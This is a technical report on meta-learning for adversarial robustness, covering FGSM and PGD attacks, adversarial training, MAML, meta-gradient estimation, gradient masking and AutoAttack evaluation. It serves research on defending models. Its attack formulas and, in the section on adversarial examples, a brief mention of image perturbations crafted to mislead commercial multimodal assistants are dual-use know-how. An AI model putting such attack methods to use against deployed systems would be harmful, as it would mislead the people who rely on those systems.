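# Meta-learning for adversarial robustness: training learning algorithms on their performance under attack

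## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and learning to learn

Meta-learning for adversarial robustness is a group of machine-learning methods for producing models that keep working when someone tampers with their inputs. Researchers design most defences against tampering by hand and apply them to one model at a time. Meta-learning automates part of that design. An optimiser adjusts parts of the learning algorithm, such as the starting weights or the rule that updates them, and scores each adjustment by how well the resulting models perform under attack. The approach combines research on adversarial examples with research on learning to learn, which developed separately, and uses terms from both.

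### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within a set limit, to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that changes too small to see could alter an image classifier's prediction at will. The same images often fooled a second network with a different design or training data, so an attacker can prepare them on one model and use them on another. Current systems remain vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used publicly available image models to craft changes that misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others.

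Any claim of robustness depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker modifies the inputs to a trained model but not its training data. Experiments on defences usually assume a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the system, including its weights. This is a demanding assumption, but a defence that withstands such an attacker does not depend on keeping the system's details secret.

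The usual limit is on the L-infinity norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. Under a limit of ε, the attacker may change every number in an image, but none by more than ε. Digital images commonly store each colour value of a pixel in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales these values to between 0 and 1 before passing them to a network. A limit of 8/255, the standard setting for small colour images, therefore allows a shift of 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range. If a pixel has a red value of 120, the attacker may move it anywhere between 112 and 128, and may shift every other colour value in the image by up to 8 levels too.

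Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why such a small shift can matter. Take a model that multiplies each of its *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. For a fixed limit ε, the attacker can therefore change the sum more in a larger image, which has more values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move the sum by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size changes the sum much less because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though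 not linear, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

That argument leads directly to an attack. Write θ for the model's weights, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can instead compute the gradient with respect to the input, and so learn in which direction to move each pixel value to make the prediction worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step in that direction:

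$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves by the full ε. The attack requires only one gradient computation, but it is rather crude because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

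$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the limit back to its edge. Despite its name, PGD increases the loss, which is equivalent to gradient descent on the negative of the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established PGD as the standard attack and, for CIFAR-10, used a limit of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale.

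Suppose an attack with those settings, which begins from a random point within the limit, has changed a pixel's red value from 120 in the original image to 127. For the next step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image and finds that the loss rises with this value. Adding 2 gives 129, which is 9 levels from the original, so the projection sets it back to 128. If the gradient had pointed the other way, the value would have dropped to 125 and the projection would have left it there. The attacker does this for all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the new image.

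PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is reasonable given their experiments, but it does not cover other kinds of attack, and it depends on the gradients being informative. When they are not, a model can look robust without being so, a problem known as gradient masking.

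### Adversarial training

If an attacker can find damaging inputs this cheaply, so can whoever trains the model. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs that the training procedure regenerates as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation problem nested in another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

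The inner part searches for the perturbation δ, within the limit, that most increases the current model's loss on a given input. The outer part searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current weights and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked images.

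This procedure takes a shortcut by treating the attacked images as fixed during the weight update, although different weights would have called for a different attack. By Danskin's theorem, the update still moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss under attack if the loss is smooth and the attack is perfect. Neither condition holds for the usual neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the loss under attack decreased steadily during training.

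A network's robustness depends a good deal on the strength of the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and FGSM images, weighted equally, and cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues later found that this training fails at larger perturbation limits, because the network overfits to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and remains vulnerable to PGD. Training against PGD worked better, although it lowered clean accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly without an attack). Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the same share under a stated attack, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Because these figures differ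 so much for the same network, a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is reported with it.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy adjustable with a loss called TRADES. It adds to the ordinary loss on the clean input a weighted penalty for how far an allowed perturbation can shift the model's output. Raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%.

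*Contract And Conquer* (2026) still singles out adversarial training and its variants among empirical defences, which rest on experiment and offer no proof that an adversarial example is absent. But these methods are slow, because every weight update has to wait for an attack. The TRADES paper puts the slowdown at more than tenfold compared with ordinary training. Network size matters too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every image. The conventional method also relies on a large training set, which many applications lack.

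### Learning to learn

Most meta-learning research set out to address scarce data. A standard model learns one task from many examples, and Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) point out in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that testing a classifier on cats and dogs doesn't show whether it could tell cats from horses. But both tasks require a model to locate the animal and pick out its ears, nose and outline. Meta-learning tries to extract what a family of tasks shares, so that a model can learn a new task in that family from little data. Usage of the term varies, but *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the common core as improving a learning algorithm over many learning episodes.

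One example of a few-shot task is to distinguish five kinds of animal given five labelled photographs of each, which researchers call a 5-way 5-shot task. These 25 photographs are the support data, the examples that the learning algorithm may learn from. The query data are further photographs of the same five kinds of animal, which researchers keep out of training and use to score the result.

The inner loop runs the learning algorithm, which uses the support data to train a model, often in a few gradient steps. The outer loop measures that model's loss on the query data and adjusts the learning algorithm to reduce it. The outer loop repeats this over many tasks, treating each task as ordinary training treats a single image. The parts of the learning algorithm that the outer loop can change are called meta-parameters, written φ. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) lists starting weights,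 learning rates and batch sizes as examples.

Adversarial training and meta-learning use the terms "inner" and "outer" differently. In papers on adversarial training, "inner" usually refers to the search for the worst perturbation and "outer" to the training of the weights. In meta-learning, the inner loop trains the weights and the outer loop changes how that training happens. The rest of this report uses the meta-learning sense.

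The tasks usually come from one large labelled collection. Mini-ImageNet, a common benchmark, has 64 classes of photographs for meta-training and other classes for validation and testing. Sixty-four classes yield more than 7.6 million different groups of five, so the outer loop has plenty of tasks. At test time the experimenter draws five of the test classes, runs the inner loop on their support data with the meta-parameters frozen, and reports accuracy on the query data. A good score therefore means that the algorithm learns well on classes that were not used to develop it.

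The standard case is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Its meta-parameters φ are the network's starting weights, and its inner loop is plain gradient descent. For task *i*, with support data *S* and query data *Q*, one inner step gives the adapted weights

$$\theta_i = \phi - \eta \, \nabla_\phi L(\phi, S_i)$$

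and the outer loop then updates the starting weights across a batch of tasks:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta \, \nabla_\phi \sum_i L(\theta_i, Q_i)$$

where η and β are step sizes and *L* is now the loss over a whole set of examples. The second formula measures the loss at the adapted weights but takes the gradient with respect to the starting weights, so the computation has to run back through the inner step, a gradient of a gradient. This is also where MAML parts company with ordinary pretraining. Pretraining looks for weights that already do well on average. MAML's starting weights may do badly as they stand, provided that a step or two of learning from them leads somewhere good.

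Finn and colleagues illustrated the difference with tasks that each required fitting a sine wave of random height and phase from a handful of points. A network pretrained on all the waves had been trained on contradictory outputs for the same input, and it could not adapt to a new wave from so few points. The MAML network adapted successfully, and it recovered the whole curve even when all the points lay in one half of the input range. On 5-way 5-shot tasks from Mini-ImageNet, where guessing gives 20%, MAML reached 63.1% accuracy, against 49.8% for a baseline that fine-tuned a conventional network.

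None of this improves robustness, because the outer loop scores only clean query images. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) attacked three other few-shot learners with 20-step PGD at a limit of 8/255. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, the learners had clean accuracies of 70% to 78%, but all had robust accuracies of 0.00%. Goldblum and colleagues also started from ordinary MAML weights and ran adversarial training on the support data of each new task, which gave a robust accuracy of 1.55%. A handful of images is evidently too few to make a model robust if the starting weights provide no robustness.

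Conventional adversarial training does not fill the gap by itself either, because it produces one set of weights for one fixed set of classes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that the standard recipes do not apply directly to MAML, where learning happens at two levels and it is not obvious which level should include the attack. The natural approach is to have the outer loop optimize accuracy under attack instead of accuracy on clean query data. The question is whether the resulting learning algorithm can produce robust models on tasks it has not seen.

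## The meta-loss and how it is optimised

To score a learning algorithm on robustness, the outer loop needs a loss that includes an attack. Write *A*(φ, *S*) for the weights that a learning algorithm *A* produces from support data *S* when its meta-parameters are φ. The general objective is then

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(S,Q)} \left[ \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{(x,y) \in Q} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(A(\phi, S),\, x + \delta,\, y\big) \right]$$

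The expectation runs over tasks, each with its own support data *S* and query data *Q*. The expression in brackets is the meta-loss for one task, which is the trained model's average loss on the query examples after an attacker has changed each one to raise that loss as much as the limit ε allows. Goldblum and colleagues formulated this objective for the case where φ is a set of starting weights, and based a few-shot method called adversarial querying on it. The objective reduces to ordinary meta-learning when ε is zero, and to ordinary adversarial training when the algorithm ignores its support data and returns φ as the weights.

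The formula nests three optimisation problems. Inner training first fits the weights to the support data. With those weights fixed, the attack then searches for the worst perturbation of each query example. Finally, the outer update changes φ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples, and the process repeats on new tasks. Because the attack comes after training, the inner loop can run entirely on clean data, in which case any robustness has to come from φ.

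Almost any part of a learning algorithm can serve as φ. It can be the starting weights, as in MAML, the step sizes, or a small neural network that computes the weight updates (a learned optimizer). It can also be the loss function, the training images, the weight given to each training example, a hyperparameter such as the strength of weight decay, or the architecture. For a transformer that learns from examples in its prompt, φ is the transformer's weights, and the inner loop is the computation it performs on those examples. The choice of φ affects how the outer loop can work, because the meta-loss has a gradient with respect to a continuous quantity such as a step size, but not with respect to the number of layers.

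### A worked example

A small linear example shows how an attack in the outer loop can make clean training produce a robust model. The task is to predict a label *y* of +1 or −1 from 51 features. One feature is strong, with a mean of 1.0 when multiplied by the label, and the other fifty are weak, with a mean of 0.2 each. The attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.3, which is enough to reverse the sign of a weak feature's mean but not the strong feature's.

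The model scores an input as *w·x*, and its margin *m* = *y*(*w·x*) is positive when the prediction is correct. All weights start at zero. The inner loop takes one gradient step on clean data, using the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−*m*)) and a separate learned step size φ_*j* for each feature. At zero weights, the gradient for feature *j* averages −½μ_*j*, where μ_*j* is the feature's mean, so the step gives

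$$w_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_j\,\mu_j$$

As with any linear model under this kind of limit, the best attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If no step size is negative, the average margins are

$$m_{\text{clean}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \phi_j\,\mu_j^2, \qquad m_{\text{attacked}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \phi_j\,\mu_j(\mu_j - \epsilon)$$

With every step size at 2, each weight equals its feature's mean. The clean margin is 1.0 + 50 × 0.04 = 3.0. The absolute weights add up to 11, so the attacker can subtract 3.3, which leaves an attacked margin of −0.3. With the weak features' step sizes at 0, the model uses only the strong feature. The clean margin falls to 1.0, but the attacked margin rises to 0.7, because the weak features together add 2.0 to the clean margin but let the attacker subtract an extra 3.0.

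The outer gradient leads to the same conclusion without comparing the two models. A small increase in one weak step size raises the clean margin at a rate of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 and changes the attacked margin at a rate of ½ × 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.01. To turn these rates into gradients of the logistic loss, suppose that every query example lies at its class mean. With all step sizes at 2, the gradient of the meta-loss for that step size is about −0.0009 on clean query examples and +0.0057 on attacked ones. Gradient descent therefore increases the weak step size in the first case and decreases it in the second. For the strong feature, both gradients are negative, so the step size grows in both cases.

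The two cases use the same inner loop, with the same clean data and gradients, and differ only in the score. Under attack, the outer loop reduces a weak step size to zero and stops there, because a negative step size would give the weight the wrong sign and reduce both margins.

The result also depends on what φ contains. If all 51 features shared one step size φ, the attacked margin would be −0.15φ, so the outer loop could do no better than to set φ to zero and learn nothing. Separate step sizes help because the outer loop can treat features differently, but this helps on new tasks only if the same features are weak there too.

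### Estimating the outer gradient

In the example, the outer gradient was easy to work out by hand because there was only one inner step. With a neural network and many inner steps, the chain rule splits this gradient into two factors: the effect of φ on the final weights, and the effect of those weights on the attacked query loss. Most of the difficulty is in computing the first factor, since the second is an ordinary gradient computed on attacked images.

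The direct approach is unrolling, which differentiates back through every inner step, as MAML does. Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, write out the result for MAML with *K* inner steps of size η:

$$\nabla_\phi = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1})\; g$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the query loss (in robust meta-learning, the attacked query loss) at the final weights. *H*_*k* is the Hessian of the support loss at step *k*, the matrix of its second derivatives. For a network of 100,000 weights, a Hessian has ten billion entries, but software never builds the full matrix. It computes only the product of each Hessian with a vector, which it can do by differentiating the dot product of the support loss's gradient and that vector.

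Unrolling gives the exact gradient of the inner loop as it ran, but the time and memory it needs grow in proportion to *K*. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) explains that checkpointing reduces the memory by storing only some of the intermediate weights and recomputing the rest when needed, which takes extra computation. *PERK* (2025), which applies meta-learning to reasoning over long texts, uses truncation instead, running every inner step but differentiating through only the last few. The first-order approximation sets every Hessian to zero, so the outer gradient is just *g* and the time and memory needed to differentiate no longer depend on *K*.

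The shortcuts introduce bias, which is easiest to see along a single direction in which the loss has constant curvature *h*. If η*h* is 0.1, each inner step multiplies the influence of the starting weights by 0.9, so about 35% of it remains after ten steps. The table compares the estimates for this case. Zhang and colleagues' binomial method expands the product above and drops every term that contains more than a chosen number of Hessians. It can compute many of the remaining terms in parallel.

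| Estimator | Successive rounds of Hessian-vector products | Estimated remaining influence |
|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | 10 | 0.35 (exact) |
| Truncated to the last 3 steps | 3 | 0.73 |
| Binomial, terms with up to 3 Hessians | 3 | 0.33 |
| First-order | 0 | 1.00 |

Along a direction with no curvature, all four methods would give the correct value of 1. The error in the first-order estimate therefore varies between directions, which can give the outer update the wrong direction as well as the wrong length. *PERK* describes truncated gradients as only slightly less accurate, while Zhang and colleagues find that the error shrinks slowly until the truncation covers nearly all the steps. The example supports Zhang and colleagues when curvature is substantial, since differentiating through eight of the ten steps still gives 0.43. The binomial method also has a weakness, since with only one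 Hessian per term it would give 0 here.

The first-order shortcut was also designed for starting weights, where it assumes that a change in φ changes the final weights by the same amount. If φ is instead a set of training images, the images affect the weights only through the training gradient, and the derivative of that gradient with respect to a pixel is a second derivative. Dropping all second derivatives would therefore leave no outer gradient. Reptile, another first-order method, moves the starting weights towards the weights that inner training produces. Its update has no separate query loss, so it has no obvious place for an attack on query data. Goldblum and colleagues kept the second derivatives in their own MAML experiments.

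Implicit differentiation avoids storing the path altogether. It assumes that inner training has converged and asks how the end point would move if φ changed. The version for starting weights adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − φ‖² to the support loss, which gives

$$\nabla_\phi = \Big(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} H\Big)^{-1} g$$

where *H* is the Hessian at the end point. Without the penalty, a fully converged model might retain no trace of where it started, and there would be nothing for the outer loop to learn. An iterative solver approximates the inverse, so memory does not grow with the number of steps. The bias comes from stopping early, either in the inner training or in the solver. *From Sequential to Recursive* (2025) proves that unrolling and implicit differentiation give the same gradient in the limit of infinitely many steps, if the inner loop settles at a fixed point and small deviations from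 that point die away. Few-shot learners that take a handful of steps are nowhere near this limit. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method is less stable numerically than the alternatives and that backpropagation is more common in practice.

Long inner loops create a different problem for unrolling. Where η*h* is 2.1, each step multiplies the gradient by −1.1, and a hundred steps magnify it nearly 14,000 times. Where η*h* is 0.1, a hundred steps shrink it to less than a thirty-thousandth. Learned optimizers train models for thousands of steps, and Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, note that researchers in that field have turned to evolution strategies for this reason. These methods estimate the gradient by trial, without differentiating through the inner loop. They add random noise ξ to φ, run the inner loop with φ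 + ξ and again with φ − ξ, and compare the two meta-losses. Writing *M* for the meta-loss, the estimate from *P* such pairs is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \xi_i \,\big[ M(\phi + \xi_i) - M(\phi - \xi_i) \big]$$

where σ is the spread of the noise. The method needs no second derivatives and no record of the path, and it works even where the meta-loss has no derivative. It is expensive, because each pair requires two inner runs and two attacks, and the estimate is noisy unless *P* is large. It is also unbiased only for a smoothed meta-loss, averaged over the noise. In the worked example, with the average attacked margin as the score, smoothing moves the best weak step size from 0 to about 0.97σ. A step size below zero costs the margin more than one equally far above it, so the outer loop leaves some room for error.

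Waiting thousands of steps for each outer update is slow, so Huang and colleagues use a variant, persistent evolution strategies, that updates φ after every 50 inner steps. It keeps a running total of the noise from earlier segments so that the updates still account for how that noise affects later losses. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, also ran evolution strategies in segments. They chose this method over backpropagation, whose gradients can have very high variance. Their set-up resembles the worked example, with inner training on clean images and an outer score on corrupted ones, but the corruption was random and there was no attacker.

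### When the attack can stay fixed

Adversarial training treats the attacked images as fixed during a weight update, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. In meta-learning, the weights themselves depend on φ, and Danskin's theorem gives the conditions under which the outer loop can also treat the attacked images as fixed.

Let *V*(θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on one query example under the worst allowed perturbation. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, the theorem requires a closed and bounded set of allowed perturbations and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights is continuous. Then *V* has a slope in every direction *v*, given by

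$$V'(\theta; v) = \max_{\delta^*} \; v^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

where the maximum runs over all the optimal perturbations δ*. If there is only one, *V* has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. The reason is that a small change in the weights may shift the best perturbation a little, but near a maximum a small allowed shift makes almost no difference to the loss.

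The outer loop can therefore run the attack, treat the attacked query images as constants, compute *g* from them and pass *g* back through inner training. It doesn't have to differentiate through the steps of PGD. In the worked example this is exact because, as long as all step sizes are positive, the best attack shifts every feature by the full 0.3 against the label, whatever the values of φ.

Danskin's theorem covers only the first derivative of the worst-case loss, so it does not automatically extend to an inner loop that also trains on attacked data. Unrolling such a loop requires differentiating each training gradient, which can add a term for how the attack changes with the weights. Holding the inner attacks fixed ignores this term. This is an additional approximation, though often a mild one for L-infinity attacks, because their perturbations tend to sit at the limit for each pixel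 and stay there when the weights change slightly.

Even for query data, a smooth loss and a perfect attack do not guarantee that a small gradient descent step lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that the gradient at any optimal perturbation gives a direction that lowers this loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample in which several perturbations are optimal and a descent step using the gradient at one of them raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023), illustrate the problem with the largest value of *xδ* for δ between −1 and 1, which is |*x*|. At *x* = 0 every δ is optimal. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent lowers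 *x*, but |*x*| increases in both directions.

This happens at the solution of the worked example. When a weak step size is zero, so is the feature's weight, and the attacker can shift the feature by any amount without affecting the loss. If PGD starts from a random point, it leaves the feature there. In five cases out of six, the resulting gradient causes the outer loop to increase the step size again, which makes the model less robust. The error corrects itself at the next update, because the attack responds as soon as the weight is positive. Something similar may explain why Cevher finds that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice. Latorre and colleagues' method, which combines several optimal perturbations, made a CIFAR-10 network robust faster early in training. But standard PGD training did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two very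 common components, and they could not explain why.

An attack that falls short of the optimum is a more serious problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-weight example with the loss max(θ*x*′, 0)², where the attacker chooses *x*′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the best attack is *x*′ = 1, which has a loss of 1 and a gradient of 2. But the loss is flat at *x*′ = 0, and an attack that stops there has a loss of 0 and a gradient of 0, so training halts even though the model is still vulnerable.

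In the worked example, an attack with too few steps can reverse the result. Suppose PGD starts from the clean input and moves each feature by 0.05 per step. After six steps it reaches the limit of 0.3, and the outer gradient correctly reduces the step sizes for the weak features. After three steps it has moved each feature by only 0.15, less than the weak features' mean of 0.2. The model that uses all the features then has an attacked margin of 1.35, compared with 0.85 for the model that uses only the strong feature. The outer loop therefore increases the step sizes for the weak features, although every such increase lowers the margin under the full attack.

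Mądry and colleagues answered the objection that PGD finds only local maxima by considering an attacker who may search only a region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The theorem holds for that attacker. This argument justifies an update as progress against the perturbations that the attack found, but not against others. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, and relies on the good results of adversarial training in practice. Those results come from training one model at a time. In meta-learning, a mistake caused by a weak attack becomes part of the learning algorithm and can recur in every model it trains.

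The attack should also maximise classification error, because the goal is accuracy. Danskin's theorem, however, assumes that the attacker and the outer loop use the same loss, which is usually cross-entropy. Cevher gives the example of a dog photograph with two possible perturbations. One leads the classifier to assign probabilities of 0.49 to dog and 0.51 to cat, so it answers "cat". The other gives 0.26 to dog and 0.25 or less to each of three other classes, so the classifier still answers "dog". The attacker chooses the second because its cross-entropy is higher. The meta-loss is therefore a proxy for robust accuracy, and lowering it does not always reduce the number of successful attacks.

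### What the attack costs

PGD needs one gradient per step, so an *n*-step attack followed by a weight update takes *n* + 1 gradient computations (eight for a 7-step attack), compared with one for clean training. Goldblum and colleagues give the same factor of *n* + 1 for adversarial querying relative to standard meta-learning.

However, the factor applies only to the query data if the inner loop trains on clean images. In MAML with ten inner steps, for example, a clean outer update needs ten support gradients, ten Hessian-vector products and one query gradient. A 7-step attack raises the total from 21 computations to 28, an increase of a third. This count weights all computations equally, but Hessian-vector products take more compute than gradients, which makes the attack's share smaller. A query set larger than the support set makes it bigger.

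Measured times also rise by less than a factor of eight. The table's first three rows come from Goldblum and colleagues and the last two from Wang and colleagues. Epochs are not comparable between the two sets of rows. ProtoNet classifies an image by the nearest class average. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet retrain only a network's last layer, R2-D2 with ridge regression and MetaOptNet with a support vector machine.

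| Method and attack on query data | Minutes per epoch, clean | Minutes per epoch, attacked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet, PGD | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| R2-D2, PGD | 4.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| MetaOptNet, PGD | 19.5 | 92.6 | 4.7 |
| MAML, 10-step PGD | 42 | 54 | 1.3 |
| MAML, FGSM | 42 | 44 | 1.05 |

The MAML rows fit the explanation that inner training and second derivatives already account for most of the computation. ProtoNet does not fit it, since it has no inner gradient steps and should come close to the full factor. Loading images and other fixed overhead probably take up much of its time. Goldblum and colleagues' pseudocode for PGD also stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, so *n* is a maximum. Stopping early saves computation, but the attack often ends before it reaches the worst perturbation, which Danskin's theorem requires.

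For a learned optimizer, the extra computation needed for attacks depends on how often the outer loop evaluates the loss. Metz and colleagues trained each model for up to 10,000 inner steps, so a 20-step attack on a single batch at the end of the longest runs would add about 0.2% to the number of gradients. But the usual meta-loss for learned optimizers, which Huang and colleagues also use, sums the loss over all inner steps. Computing each of those losses under attack would require 20 extra gradients per inner step, and evolution strategies would repeat the whole computation for every noisy copy of φ.

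## The attack inside the meta-loss

A strong attack takes a lot of compute, but using a faster, weaker one in the outer loop can make models appear more robust than they are. The outer loop lowers the loss only under the attack it runs, so the meta-loss can fall either because the trained models become more robust or because that particular attack stops working on them. The objective does not distinguish between these cases. In the worked example, an attack with too few steps led the outer loop to rely on weak features. Gradient masking is a separate problem, in which the attack has enough steps but no useful gradient to follow.

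### How masking lowers the meta-loss

For example, a two-class model might classify an image correctly. The model gives each class a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities, and the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the other's. The worst allowed perturbation would make it 1 lower. PGD finds this perturbation, and the loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31.

Multiplying all the model's logits by 30 leaves every prediction the same, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the lead on the clean image is now 150, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains a factor of e^(−150), or about 10^(−65). The number format that most networks use rounds this to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and leaves the image where it started. The measured loss is 0, although the true worst-case loss has risen to 30.

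An outer loop that can change the scale of the logits may or may not find this solution. On this image, doubling the logits raises the attacked loss to 2.13 because PGD still works at that scale, so small gradient steps would lead away from masking. Evolution strategies with enough noise, or a search that compares whole candidates, could get past this rise in the loss. Images that no allowed perturbation can cause to be misclassified also push the scale up from the start, because a larger scale lowers their loss.

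Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. The network's clean accuracy was 81.3%, and an improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.7%, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack made PGD effective again, and the robust accuracy under several attacks combined was 40.2%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 43.2%, but an outer loop that ran only the cross-entropy attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

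### Signs of masking and the standard tests

Many designers of defences have made this mistake by hand. Zhang and colleagues, in the paper on laundering AI authority, recount that seven of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference, ICLR, relied on uninformative gradients, and that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around all seven. A later group broke thirteen more defences from 2018 to 2020. Athalye and his co-authors also published a list of warning signs, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, used to check their own method:

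- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. More steps should help, unless the gradients point the wrong way.
- A black-box attack, which does not use the model's weights, succeeds more often than a white-box attack. An attacker who knows more should not do worse.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the limit does not raise the attack's success rate.
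- An attack with no limit fails on some images, although it could replace each image with a completely different one.

The usual black-box test is a transfer attack. The tester trains a second model, called a surrogate, attacks it with full access to its weights, and tries the resulting images on the defended model. Because this attack does not use the defended model's gradients, masking those gradients does not block it.

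These signs can expose masking, but their absence does not rule it out. Croce and Hein found that researchers sometimes overestimated robustness even when they tried to follow published guidelines. Croce and Hein traced the problem to PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and the habit of testing with only one kind of attack. To address this, they built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings to tune.

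Two of the four use Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, first after 22% of its steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on the difference of logits ratio:

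$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*_*y* is the logit of the correct class, and *z*_(1) and *z*_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 30 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so this kind of masking no longer works. AutoAttack runs a variant of this loss against nine wrong classes in turn. A 5-way task has only four wrong classes, so a few-shot evaluation has to reduce the number of target classes from nine to at most four.

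The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the logit-ratio loss. Square Attack alone reduced robust accuracy below the published figure on all nine MNIST models. PGD training held up much better. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

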